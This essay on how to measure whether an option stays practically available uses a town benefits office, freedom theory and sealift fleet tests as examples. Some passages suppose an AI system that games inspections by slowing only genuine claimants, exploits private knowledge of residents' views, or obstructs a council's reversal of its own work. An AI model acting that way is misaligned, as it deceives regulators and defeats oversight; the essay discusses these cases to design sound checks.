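Ian Carter, a political philosopher, defends the value of freedom as such. As Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes the specific value of a liberty, such as the freedom to practise a religion, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as liberty. Carter compares freedom to money, which people want partly because it will buy whatever they turn out to want. On this view, part of the case for keeping a clerk remains even if residents are convinced they will never need one. That part depends on people having some future wants that nobody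 can predict, not on a forecast that they will need a clerk.

Carter also makes the stronger claim that freedom has value regardless of the worth of the actions it permits or its other consequences. If that is right, no amount of persuasion can reduce the value to zero. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects Carter's claim. It treats freedom as an enabler, meaning that some actions are valuable only if people perform them freely, but the freedom adds no value of its own.

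Even if that criticism is right, an option can matter to people who never take it if some actions lose their value when there is no alternative. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has turned down food. The philosopher Thomas Hurka similarly argued in 1987 that agency requires being able to reject options. A resident who uses the automated service because it is the only one hasn't chosen it over a clerk. Her use of it is also poor evidence that the service is good, since she would have to use it even if it were bad.

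A duty-holder might reply that residents no longer care whether they have a choice. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that autonomy makes a person's life go better whether or not she values it. That assumption would defeat the reply, but a reader who thinks things are good for people only if they want them has no reason to accept it.

None of this puts a value on the counter that the town could compare with the 5 units of upkeep. People can have plenty of freedom, and plenty of things to reject, without a staffed counter. It is also hard to make precise the idea that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that he argues should hold if it is, and derives a paradox from them. One condition concerns adding an option that any rational person would rank below those already available.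 An unwanted counter needn't be such an option, since a reasonable person could prefer a clerk even if nobody in town currently does. But someone still has to decide which added options count, and that is part of the larger problem of ranking sets of options.

### What else the upkeep could buy

In a town of 1,000 people, upkeep of 5 units per person comes to 5,000 units a year, which other residents will want to use for other things now. Those forgone uses may have option value too. For example, closing the counter could pay for a clinic that most residents don't need yet but might later. Reiling and Anderson raise the same issue about dams, asking why economists should count the option value of the landscape a dam would destroy but not that of what the dam would produce.

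The cost of upkeep is a good reason not to keep every option, but it doesn't justify using current demand to decide which ones to keep. That would reward the duty-holder for making options unpopular. A council can avoid this by setting a budget for upkeep and choosing what to spend it on, though it will still have to explain to people on a waiting list why it is paying clerks whom nobody visits.

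### When an extra option does harm

Gerald Dworkin's 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?* gives examples in which it isn't. Stanners (2017) sorts the harms Dworkin describes under headings that include the burden of deciding, responsibility for the choice, and pressure to conform. All three could arise at the benefits office. A claimant has to work out which service would treat her better. If the automated system makes a mistake, an official can tell her that she should have gone to the counter. And once asking for a clerk is optional, her neighbours may think that only people with something to hide would ask for one. The philosopher David Velleman pointed to a related harm, that a person who could have chosen otherwise may have to justify staying as she is.

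The evidence that choice is generally a burden is weak. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero, with harm in some studies and a benefit in others. Most of this research concerns shopping, so it offers little evidence about blame or social pressure. The town can also keep the counter usable without asking every claimant to choose every time. Sending claims to the automated system by default and making the counter easy to find would remove most of the effort of deciding. But if the default is so quiet that residents forget the counter exists, it becomes a form of concealment.

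### Giving up an option on purpose

Sometimes people are better off without an option they could have kept. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, observed that an army can strengthen its position by burning the bridge behind it, because the enemy then knows the army can't retreat. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Kreps's formula can't describe either case, because adding an option to a set never lowers the set's total. Dekel and colleagues extend the model to people who prefer commitment in some contingencies. A town whose clerks used to favour their relatives might reasonably want to make assessment by hand impossible.

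But Ulysses chose to be tied up, and the crew untied him afterwards. A mandate can allow for this by letting residents vote to close an option for a limited time, while forbidding the duty-holder to close it for them. The vote may not protect residents, though, because a duty-holder that could talk them out of using the counter could perhaps also talk them into abolishing it. Closing the counter for good would also bind residents who aren't born yet and so can't vote.

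### If the people who decide later are unwise

An option is also worth less if the people who hold it will use it badly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good still argue for preventing extinction, because later generations could decide to stop. The post argues that people are least likely to have the power or the will to stop in the futures where stopping would be best. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, whose decisions would be worse than those of people today.

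The benefits office has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 20% is now the chance that returning to clerks would be right, rather than the chance that residents will want to. If residents would recognise the need only half the time, the value of keeping the option falls from 10 units to 5, which barely covers the upkeep. If they would recognise it one time in ten, the value falls to 1. Mistaken returns to clerks would reduce the value further. A duty-holder that is good at keeping people content makes them less likely to recognise the need, which does the most harm when the automated system is failing them in ways they don't notice.

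Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, accepts most of the criticism but still thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. He argues that later people will know more and that some risks will remain even after long reflection. One commenter adds that the argument works best when the person whose options stay open is also the one who decides. A dissatisfied resident can walk to the counter without convincing anyone else, whereas a society that wants to stop has to agree to stop. If she gets a better answer there, her neighbours have a reason to doubt the automated system. They wouldn't have had that reason if the counter had closed.

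## Is an option available if nobody could come to want it, or if it depends on someone's goodwill?

An option is practically available if an attempt to exercise it would probably succeed. This definition doesn't depend on what people currently want, but it assumes that they are able to make the attempt and that whoever controls the option will let it succeed. For example, a duty-holder could run an excellent counter that residents cannot bring themselves to approach, or could keep the counter open only for as long as that suits the duty-holder.

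### Able to succeed but unable to try

Philosophers have long explained ability by asking what would happen if a person tried. David Hume described liberty in 1748 as the power to act or not act as one's will decides, and thought that everyone has it "who is not a prisoner and in chains". The modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, is:

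A person has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried to do A.

G. E. Moore's 1912 version used "chose" instead of "tried". But Kittle (2023) points out in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that people do some things without first choosing to. Many philosophers settled on "tried" because it assumes less about how actions come about.

Practical availability adds a probability to this analysis, which helps with some awkward cases. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses can still make such putts. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the opposite case of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. A score based on 100 attempts accounts for both, whereas a single test visit to the benefits office could mislead an inspector either way.

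Kenny also observed that he could pick a card that was red or black on request, but not a red one. Similarly, if a helpline connects callers at random to a clerk or a machine, every caller reaches one or the other, but nobody can choose to reach a clerk. The mandate therefore has to name the clerk as a separate option.

"Can" is ambiguous in another way. A trained tennis player without a racquet or court can serve in the sense that she has the skill, which philosophers call a general ability. She has the specific ability only when she also has a racquet, a ball and somewhere to play. Similarly, a retired clerk still knows how to assess a claim, but he cannot assess one without access to the records or the legal authority to decide. An option is practically available only when someone has both the skill and the opportunity.

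None of this helps with an objection that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of red candy. He has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood. Kittle calls him Larry and sets out the difficulty roughly like this:

1. If Larry tried to take a piece, he would succeed.
2. Because of his aversion, Larry cannot try.
3. He can take a piece only by trying to.
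4. So he cannot take a piece, although the conditional analysis implies that he can.

A duty-holder could put a whole town in Larry's position. Suppose it spends ten years getting residents to associate the counter with fraud investigations, until 90 of every 100 panic at the thought of going in. The clerks remain competent, and inspectors succeed on 95 of 100 visits, so the score is 95%. But the inspectors were all able to go in, and the chance that a randomly chosen resident could get a clerk to assess her claim is only 0.10 × 0.95, or about 10%.

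A theory of freedom that counts only physical obstacles would miss it too. Garnett (2022) notes in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* that, on such theories, someone paralysed with indecision by a vast range of options is still very free.

### Attempts to repair the conditional

Christopher Peacocke proposed an extra condition, that the possibility of the person's trying must be "close". A possibility is distant if people can reasonably rely on its not happening. Toxic fumes entering a railway carriage is a distant possibility if the carriage is sealed, but a close one if only some badly stacked luggage happens to be blocking them. Larry's trying is a distant possibility, so the condition correctly implies that he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a person whose aversion is a passing mood. She might easily have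 been in a different mood, so her trying is a close possibility, but she still can't take the candy now. This counterexample matters less to a mandate than to a theory of ability, because a resident whose fear comes and goes can visit the counter on a better day.

Roderick Chisholm instead required that nothing already be sufficient to cause the person not to try. This condition would not work in a mandate, because if every decision has sufficient causes, nobody who stayed away from the counter could have gone, and every unused option would count as unavailable.

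Another repair replaces trying with "bringing oneself" to act. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this either denies people abilities they obviously have or fails to deal with cases like Larry's. Kittle reaches a similar conclusion about a conditional analysis that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017.

Drafters can measure separately whether residents are able to try and whether their attempts succeed, even without a successful theory of "can".

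### Do people's wants come back in?

Asking what residents can bring themselves to do may seem to make the measure depend on their wants again. In *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (2007), Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees accept that including preferences in the definition of freedom raises Berlin's problem of the contented prisoner, but they argue that leaving preferences out also has counter-intuitive results.

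Under Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's "pure negative" theory, a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent it. Dowding and van Hees objected that this theory implies that a person's preferences, in themselves, help determine her freedom.

Suppose a guard is disposed to bolt a door whenever he notices that a resident wants to leave, and to unbolt it when she no longer does. She then seems to be free to leave only when she doesn't want to.

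Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences can Affect One's Freedom*, reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence on preferences. Dependence is direct if a change in what a person wants by itself makes her more or less free. It is indirect if the change affects her freedom through what other people do. Carter and Kramer reject direct dependence but accept indirect dependence as unavoidable and unobjectionable. The guard who would bolt the door if the resident wanted to leave is an indirect case, since the bolt is what stops her. Because she would have to want to leave before she seriously tried to, she was never free to go, even while the door was unbolted.

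Satisfied demand depends directly on what people want, whereas practical availability can depend on it only indirectly. If fewer people visit a counter, for example, the clerks may get out of practice and attempts may start to fail. The score then falls, as it should, but a duty-holder that reduces visits so that the clerks will forget their work is still doing something objectionable.

The guard example also shows how inspections could mislead a regulator. An AI system that talks to residents every day might work out who really wants a clerk and put only those people in a slow queue, while inspectors with invented claims get through quickly. The regulator would therefore also have to follow some real claimants.

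Dowding and van Hees suggested that a definition could avoid the difficulties by considering the intentions of the people who impose a constraint. This would work poorly in a mandate, because a company that shortens the counter's hours may intend to save money, to discourage visitors, or both, and skills can fade without anyone intending it. In their rejoinder, *Counterfactual Success Again* (Dowding and van Hees, 2008), they say that they want a conception of freedom that will eventually allow people to measure it across groups and societies. A regulator also needs a definition it can measure, and it can measure queues more easily than intentions.

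### Unwilling or unable?

Political philosophers face Larry's problem on a larger scale when they ask which reforms a society could achieve. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith say that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if "we could actually bring [it] about". Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood offer an influential definition on which an action is feasible if it is reasonably likely to succeed given that someone tries. This is very close to practical availability, and it raises the same question of whether people who will not try count as unable.

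David Estlund thinks that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried, and that being unable to bring yourself to do something generally doesn't make you unable to do it. He imagines a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. The man would succeed if he tried, so few people would accept the excuse. If unwillingness counted as inability, people could escape their obligations by being selfish enough.

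Southwood, in *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. In the materialistic society of Pecunia, progressive taxation could modestly improve the position of the poor, but only if the middle-class majority kept working just as hard for less money. Southwood calls the improvement infeasible because most of them cannot bring themselves to do so. A definition that assumes everyone tries cannot account for this obstacle, which is that most of the middle class won't try.

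The disagreement is partly about what the concept is for. Estlund wants to know what people can be excused from, a finance minister in Pecunia wants to know what a tax would achieve, and a mandate has to establish what the duty-holder has done to an option. The man with the rubbish would benefit if his selfishness counted as inability, which gives Estlund a good reason not to count it. That reason doesn't apply to residents who are too frightened to approach the counter, because the duty-holder benefits if they are called merely unwilling.

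However, the mandate cannot count every kind of reluctance. If it did, each resident who was happy with the automated service would lower the score. The regulator would be fining the duty-holder for running a good service, and would again be measuring demand rather than availability.

A workable test is whether a good reason would overcome a resident's reluctance. Someone who is content with the automated service will go to a clerk if the system wrongly stops her payments, whereas Larry won't take the candy even if he is hungry. A regulator could offer a random sample of residents enough money to make a visit worthwhile, and count how many go. Those who go were able to try all along, whatever they had preferred. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a vegetarian may turn down money to eat meat even though she is able to eat it. The regulator would have to ask people why they refused,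 and their reasons may have come from a persuasive duty-holder.

Awareness is simpler to test. Pettit lists concealing a door alongside locking it and jamming it. The regulator can detect concealment by asking people what they would do if the automated system refused to correct a mistake, and recording how many could find the counter. It doesn't need to ask whether they want to use it.

The measure for an ordinary resident then has three parts:

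availability = a × c × s

Here a is the chance that she knows about the option or would find out in time. Given that she knows, c is the chance that she could bring herself to try if she had a good reason. Given that she tries, s is the chance that she succeeds. The figures below are invented.

| What the duty-holder does | a | c | s | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a well-known, competent counter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |
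| Stops mentioning it | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Makes residents afraid of it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Lets the clerks' skills lapse | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Convinces residents that they are better off without it | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |

A test of success alone would give 95% in every row except the one for lapsed skills. The last row matches the first because residents who have changed their minds can still change them back. The duty-holder therefore still loses nothing by ordinary persuasion, but can no longer score well by persuading people so thoroughly that they could not reconsider.

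### When nobody can reverse a decision alone

Most reversals by a society need many people to act together. In *Feasibility*, Zofia Stemplowska argues that some things that seem feasible, especially collective ones, are not. She proposes replacing the conditional account with a "constrained" account.

Any conditional test is hard to apply to collective options because it is unclear what it means for a group to try. If trying means that every member does their part, almost anything a town could physically do is available to it, including things its residents have no way to organise.

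Suppose the council will go back to assessing all claims by hand if 400 of the 1,000 residents move their claims to the counter in the same month. Moving a claim costs a resident 3 units of trouble. It is worth 10 units to her if enough others move too, and nothing if they don't. If p is her estimate of the chance that enough others will move, she expects to gain by moving only if

10p − 3 > 0

which means that p must be above 0.3. Every resident might want the clerks back, and every one of them might still put p at 0.2 and stay where she is. Yet the option passes the conditional test at both levels. Any resident who tried to move her claim would succeed, and any 400 who moved together would bring back the clerks.

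A duty-holder can exploit this without changing what anyone wants, simply by keeping residents from finding out what their neighbours want. It might announce, truthfully, that 97% of last month's claims went through the automated system. Residents would probably conclude that most people were content, although many were waiting for someone else to act first. An AI system that talks to every resident in private may have information that no resident has about how many are dissatisfied.

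The council could remove much of the difficulty with a pledge that takes effect only once 400 people sign. If too few sign, nobody moves and nobody bears the 3 units of trouble. A resident who signs therefore expects to gain 7p, which is positive however small p is, as long as signing takes almost no effort. A ballot would work similarly. So for a collective option, the mandate has to protect the means of acting together. Residents need a way to learn what others want, a procedure for starting the reversal, and someone with a duty to carry out the result.

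A pledge would not help Pecunia, because its middle class already knows what everyone else thinks and few people would sign a pledge to work as hard for less money. A pledge helps people who are each willing to act if others do, but it cannot make unwilling people willing.

### The door-keeper's goodwill

A resident who knows about the counter and is ready to use it may still succeed only because the duty-holder lets her. Philip Pettit thinks this falls short of freedom, and his argument has the same form as Berlin's argument about the prisoner. In his example, a door-keeper can close door B whenever he likes, with impunity, and intends to close it to her, but she flatters him until he relents. If freedom only required every door to be open, she would have freed herself by flattery, which Pettit considers absurd. He concludes that freedom also requires that nobody hold that kind of power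 over the doors.

Pettit calls this the republican view, and other philosophers call it freedom as non-domination. He cites Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer who objected to liberty that depended on another person's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness". Pettit's other example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her, but what she may do depends on his remaining kind.

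Berlin's standard requires a low probability of interference with each option, while Pettit's requires that probability to be low whether the keeper is friendly or hostile. A choice between two options therefore involves four probabilities under Pettit's standard. In the benefits office, they might be as follows.

| The resident chooses | Friendly keeper | Hostile keeper |
|---|---|---|
| A: the automated service | 0 | 0 |
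| B: a clerk | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If there is a 5% chance that the keeper is hostile, the overall chance of interference with a visit to a clerk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6%. That would satisfy a rule requiring nine attempts in ten to succeed, but it would not satisfy Pettit, because a hostile keeper would still have a 90% chance of interfering.

### Is the probability of interference enough?

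Much of the debate concerns the "lucky slave", whose kindly owner never interferes. Pettit holds that a theory of freedom as non-interference implies that this slave is free. Goldwater (2020) explains in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that Carter and Kramer disagree. They think the slave is unfree because the owner would be likely to interfere if the slave stopped being subservient.

Garnett describes how Carter and Kramer also use the idea of conjunctive freedoms. A person may be free to visit the park today and free to visit the beach today, but not free to visit both if they are too far apart. A mugger's victim can still keep his wallet, but he can't both keep it and avoid being stabbed. Similarly, the flatterer can see a clerk and can criticise the keeper, but she may not be able to do both. A regulator can test for this by checking whether attempts still succeed for people who have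 recently complained about the duty-holder.

The probability reply implies that the flatterer has made a visit to the clerk more secure, which is close to the conclusion that Pettit finds absurd. If flattery lowers the chance of a hostile keeper from 20% to 5%, the chance of interference falls from about 20% to 6%. Carter and Kramer can answer that the flatterer still cannot see a clerk without flattering someone. But they also concede that the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, whereas Pettit thinks that a slave is unfree whatever the probabilities.

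Goldwater rejects both sides' assumption that a slave owner interferes only when he acts. A prison wall restricts a prisoner throughout his sentence. If it restricted him only when he pushed against it, he could free himself by sitting still. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, who also define freedom by the likelihood of interference, had discussed a city ordinance against painting houses white. Goldwater argues that the ordinance interferes with a homeowner before any constable enforces it, because it makes enforcement likely. In his view, nobody can own a slave without interfering with him, just as nobody can keep a prisoner in a cell without interfering with him.

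This is useful to an inspector, who can only guess at a keeper's future mood but can find out today who holds the records, who can dismiss the clerks, and whether a court could stop either from being misused. Goldwater's argument is less decisive when a keeper could put an obstacle in place but has not done so. Slavery is an existing legal relationship, while a company may have power over a benefits office only because nobody else knows how to run it.

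### A system that promises to undo its own work

An AI system might run the benefits office and hold all its records, and its operator might promise that the system will bring back the clerks within 30 days if the council asks. The council tests the promise once and the system complies. The option seems available because an attempt would apparently succeed, but the council can only make that attempt by asking the system. The system can become "hostile" without any ill feeling, through a fault, a change of owner or an update that alters its goals.

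The council is also most likely to ask when something has gone wrong. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the system is uncooperative. The council would want to bring back the clerks in 10% of the years when the system is cooperative and 80% of the years when it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the system is uncooperative in a year when the council asks is

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

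If the chances of interference are the same as in the table, the request has about a 28% chance of failing (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.90). Tests on random dates would have given an estimate of 6%.

This calculation uses the council's wishes only as evidence about the state of the system, and does not treat the option as less important when fewer people want it. A reversal that works in quiet years but fails in a crisis gives little protection, and tests in quiet years will not detect the problem. So even someone who accepts Carter and Kramer's view that probabilities are enough has a practical reason to adopt Pettit's stricter test and require the reversal to work even when its keeper is hostile.

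Training the system to be more cooperative lowers the 5% but does not change the 0.90. To lower the 0.90, the council has to reduce the system's control over whatever the reversal needs. It could do this through independent custody, with a separate body holding a current copy of the records, the lease on the building and the money for salaries. The council could then bring back the clerks without the system's cooperation. If a hostile system could then obstruct the reversal only one time in ten, perhaps by having corrupted the records earlier, the chance of failure in a year when the council asks would fall from 28% to about 4%.

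Rival providers offer a different protection, because a resident turned away by one can go to another. If each of two providers has an independent 5% chance of being hostile, the chance that both are hostile is 0.25%. But if both run on the same AI model, one faulty update could affect them together, and that chance could be as high as 5%.

An independent custodian could also withhold the option, so residents could end up depending on its goodwill instead. Pettit proposes giving people legal protection, backed by enough political and economic security that they don't need to please anyone. For the benefits office, that would include a right to take the custodian or the duty-holder to court. An order to bring back the clerks would achieve little if only the system could carry it out, so the court would need someone else who could do it.

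## How can availability be measured by cost, time and know-how?

A court cannot tell whether a duty-holder has kept an option available until somebody has written down what counts as success.

### The chance of success, given an attempt

In 2003 Dowding and van Hees called for a "freedom function" that would give each right or freedom a number from 0 to 1, according to how far a person can expect to be in a position to exercise it. In *Freedom, Power, and Success* (2004), Braham pointed out that nobody had properly defined such a function, then built one using game theory.

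Braham treats an attempt as a proposal that other people support or oppose. Support may take no more than a nod or a signature, and opposition may consist of failing to do something necessary. Everyone who says yes, including the person making the attempt, forms a coalition S. Let p(S) be the chance that exactly this coalition forms, and let W be the set of coalitions strong enough to make the action happen. Person i's freedom to act is then

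[Σ p(S) over every S that includes i and is in W] ÷ [Σ p(S) over every S that includes i]

The score is the chance that she tries and succeeds, divided by the chance that she tries. In Braham's example, one member of a group of four needs the consent of at least two of the other three. Suppose that each consents 80% of the time, independently. All three consent 51.2% of the time and exactly two consent 38.4% of the time, so 89.6% of her attempts succeed. If she tries on half of all days, she tries and succeeds on 44.8% of days. If someone persuades her to try on only one day in ten, that falls to about 9%. Dividing by the chance that she tries gives 89.6% in both cases, so persuasion cannot improve the score.

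Requiring her to make the attempt herself also excludes things that other people do to her. Braham doesn't want to count a man as expressing himself freely when others drag him to Downing Street and make him hold a placard. Similarly, if a benefits office reported every claim its clerks had handled, it would include claims that the office had sent to the clerks without a resident asking. Those claims show little about what happens to a resident who does ask.

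Braham also shows that an option can be blocked without any one person blocking it. If all three of the others refuse and one then changes their mind, she is still one vote short. A decayed service often has the same problem. If the clerks have retired and the records are unreadable, the duty-holder can truthfully say of each repair that it would not restore the service by itself. The regulator therefore has to order the repairs together.

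Like Berlin and Pettit, Braham considers only obstacles that people impose on each other. This leaves out the mountaineer stuck in a crevasse and the person held back by a phobia or lack of awareness. A measure of availability has to count those obstacles too.

### Adding the limits

Besides limiting cost, time and know-how, we have to rule out help from the duty-holder and specify how many other people are trying at the same time. Each limit can change the result a great deal. The invented figures below are for 100 trial claims at the same counter, and each row adds a limit to those above it.

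| What counts as success | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| A clerk eventually decides the claim correctly | 90 |
| The clerk does so within ten days | 76 |
| It takes the resident no more than two hours of her own time | 68 |
| The clerk doesn't consult the automated system | 41 |
| All of this holds while 200 residents apply in the same week | 12 |

A duty-holder that could choose its own limits could report anything from 12% to 90%, so the drafters should set the limits according to what people need. The time limit depends on how long a resident can manage without a payment. For the cost limit, the drafters have to specify whose costs it covers, because a service that costs the town little may be expensive for the people using it. For know-how, they should name in the mandate the staff who must be able to do the work, so that the duty-holder can't pass by calling in a retired clerk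 who still remembers how.

The philosopher Nicolas Côté uses nearly the same probability for a different purpose, which is to measure how much choice a person has. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes his approach, in which an option's accessibility is the chance that a person can successfully choose it if she intends to, and the size of a set of options is the sum of these chances. Two options that each work half the time therefore count as much as one that always works. That may be reasonable for his purpose, but in a mandate it would let a duty-holder reduce service at the counter and make up the total with an unreliable telephone line, so each protected option needs its own minimum.

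### Why an average hides the weakest link

Averages cause the same trouble within a single option. Suppose that bringing back the clerks takes readable records, a building, legal authority and competent staff, and that the chances of having them are 99%, 98%, 97% and 30%. The average is 81%, which sounds tolerable. But the town needs all four at once, and if they are independent the chance of that is

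0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.30 ≈ 28%

Even without independence, the chance cannot exceed 30%, the figure for the staff. It also cannot fall below 24%, the chance if no two of the four failures (with probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3% and 70%) occur together. The average is far outside that range.

Using an average would also encourage a duty-holder to spend money in the wrong place. One extra percentage point on any of the four raises the average by a quarter of a point, so the duty-holder would improve whichever was cheapest, perhaps by repainting the building. When the four are multiplied instead, an extra point for the staff raises the result about three times as much as one for the building.

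The regulator can multiply the stages' pass rates even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each rate after the first covers only the attempts that passed the stage before.

### A fleet kept for a war

The United States has measured an option in this way on a large scale. It keeps a reserve of cargo ships for moving an army overseas, and used them in the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a major crisis, ships would carry nearly 90% of Army and Marine Corps equipment, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet*. The reserve ships usually sit in port with skeleton crews and have five days to get ready for sea once ordered.

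In September 2019 the military activated 33 of the 61 ships without notice. Earlier exercises had typically involved only a few ships, but U.S. Transportation Command, which ordered this one, wanted it to be large enough to strain the network that maintains and crews the fleet. *Turbo Activation* (Mercogliano, 2019) and *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (The Maritime Executive, 2019) report the results.

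| Stage | Ships | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to receive an order | 39 of 61 | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea within five days | 27 of 33 | 81.8% |
| Free of faults that would delay a mission | 21 of 27 | 77.8% |
| All three stages | | 40.7% |

To reach the 85% goal with three equally reliable stages, each stage would have to succeed about 95% of the time. The command's target for getting ships ready for sea was only 80%, which the fleet just met. If a fifth of the ships fail at that stage, the overall rate cannot exceed 80%, even if the other stages never fail. Anyone who sets a target for each stage should first multiply the targets together to check that they meet the overall goal.

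The 40.7% is an estimate for the whole fleet. It assumes that the six fit ships outside the test would have done as well as the 33 that the military activated for it.

Most of the loss came before the test began, because twelve ships had already broken down and ten were in planned maintenance. A graphic that officials had shown Congress six months earlier listed only 13 ships as unfit. At sea, none of the four large, modern vehicle carriers in the test reached its intended 24 knots. One reached only 18 because bolts holding its turbocharger had sheared, and another overheated and reached only 16.4. Three ships had no secure communications, and on three the freshwater makers failed and the crews could not repair them under way.

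Some failures were nobody's fault. A tropical storm delayed two ships in Texas and left a third unable to pass under a bridge. If all three had been ready on time, the overall rate would still have been only about 45%. There is a good case for counting these failures anyway, since a war could start during a storm and the army needs to know how many ships would arrive. The regulator should record the causes of failure alongside the score, because whether to fine the duty-holder for bad weather is a separate decision.

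### Who can run the ships, and how many at once

The test showed few problems with crewing. The 33 ships started with 333 mariners aboard and needed 683 more, whom the unions found. Sixteen of the ships ran on steam, which has almost disappeared from commercial shipping. Mark Buzby, then head of the Maritime Administration, told Defense News that finding steam engineers had been difficult but had gone well. It didn't delay the test, but he expected it to get harder as engineers had fewer chances to keep their certificates up to date.

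The good crewing result depended on the test being small and short. Mercogliano notes that the unions advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages, which a mariner could take between permanent postings. In a war, the ships might sail for months. Buzby expected crewing problems to start after four to six months, when the first crews wanted to go home, and estimated that a long operation would be short about 1,800 people.

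If the whole fleet sailed, even the initial crews would take almost every qualified mariner. The Maritime Administration counted 11,768 qualified mariners and needed 11,678 to run the reserve and commercial fleets together. Service is voluntary, so more than 99% of them would have to agree to serve. Testing one ship can't detect this problem, because one ship can always find a crew. If two ships depend on the same engineer, each passes when tested alone, but only one can sail when both are needed.

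The same applies to any option that draws on shared staff, spare parts or money. A regulator can test part of the system and calculate whether the shared resources would be enough for the rest, but the calculation is a poor substitute for testing the whole system. People who would cover one shift may refuse to cover twenty, and suppliers may have promised the same parts to several customers.

### Later tests of the fleet

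The military repeated the exercise in August 2021 with 18 of 54 ships. Mercogliano (2021), in *Turbo Activation*, reports that 15 sailed. A hurricane kept two of the others from sailing, and quarantine rules made the activation take longer than the normal five days. The ships carried no cargo, as in 2019, and the planners did not activate every ship of any one class. Each ship that sailed could therefore get parts or crew from a sister ship in port, which would be impossible if the whole fleet went to sea.

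The Defense Department's inspector general reported in *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (DoD OIG, 2025) that the fleet lacked the vehicle-carrying capacity a war might require. The public version leaves out the readiness figures, so outsiders can't compare them with the 40.7%. According to *Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), 14 ships retired from the fleet in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, including all eight of one fast class. The military made up for lost capacity by taking over ships that had held Army equipment overseas, but 11 more ships will retire between 2027 and 2031.

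An exercise in June 2026 did include cargo. Bryson (2026), in *TURBO*, photographed soldiers and dock workers unloading the Roy P. Benavidez, the ship that had overheated in 2019. The 2019 figure left out unloading, and any failures at that stage would have lowered the total further.

### Laws that put numbers on an option

Some laws set limits like these for options that most people will never exercise. Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud computing companies to make it easier for customers to leave. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* explains that a customer can end a contract of any length with at most two months' notice. The move must typically be complete within another 30 days, according to Chan, Smallwood and colleagues, though The Art of Service's *EU Data Act* notes that this can extend to seven months. Leaving should therefore take about three months in an ordinary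 case and nine in a difficult one.

The cost limit is less complete. According to Particle.news' *EU Data Act Takes Effect, Forcing Easier Cloud Switching*, providers may charge no more than their direct costs for a switch until 12 January 2027, when switching charges generally become illegal, but they can still impose penalties for early termination. A customer with years left on a contract might therefore pay a great deal to leave even if the transfer itself is free. Limiting only one kind of charge also gives providers a reason to raise another.

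These limits may soon apply to fewer contracts, but they remain in force unchanged until the EU's Digital Omnibus package becomes law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes proposed exemptions for some contracts signed by 12 September 2025, including those for services that the provider has largely adapted to one customer. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

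The Data Act relies on a customer's old provider to cooperate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also covers providers that fail. Since January 2025, it has required banks and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives and be able to leave without disrupting their business. They must also test the plans "sufficiently" and agree an "adequate" transition period. Because the law sets no number of days, a firm can fit its plan to its own circumstances, but a supervisor has no fixed figure to enforce.

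EU product rules are more exact about time. Under the 2019 regulation on household washing machines, manufacturers must keep certain spare parts available for at least ten years after the last machine of a model goes on the market, and must deliver them within 15 working days of an order. The duty to keep parts available applies even if nobody orders one. The regulation also limits the know-how and equipment a repair may require, since people must be able to replace the parts with commonly available tools. A newer directive on repair, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, adds that parts must be sold at a reasonable price that does not deter repair.

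None of these laws specifies how many people must be able to use the option at once. If a large cloud provider failed, thousands of customers might try to move in the same month, and their exit plans might all rely on the same alternative. The laws also don't ensure that customers have all the know-how they need. A right to move data to its own computers is of little use to a company that no longer employs anyone who can run them.

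### How to pass a test without keeping the option

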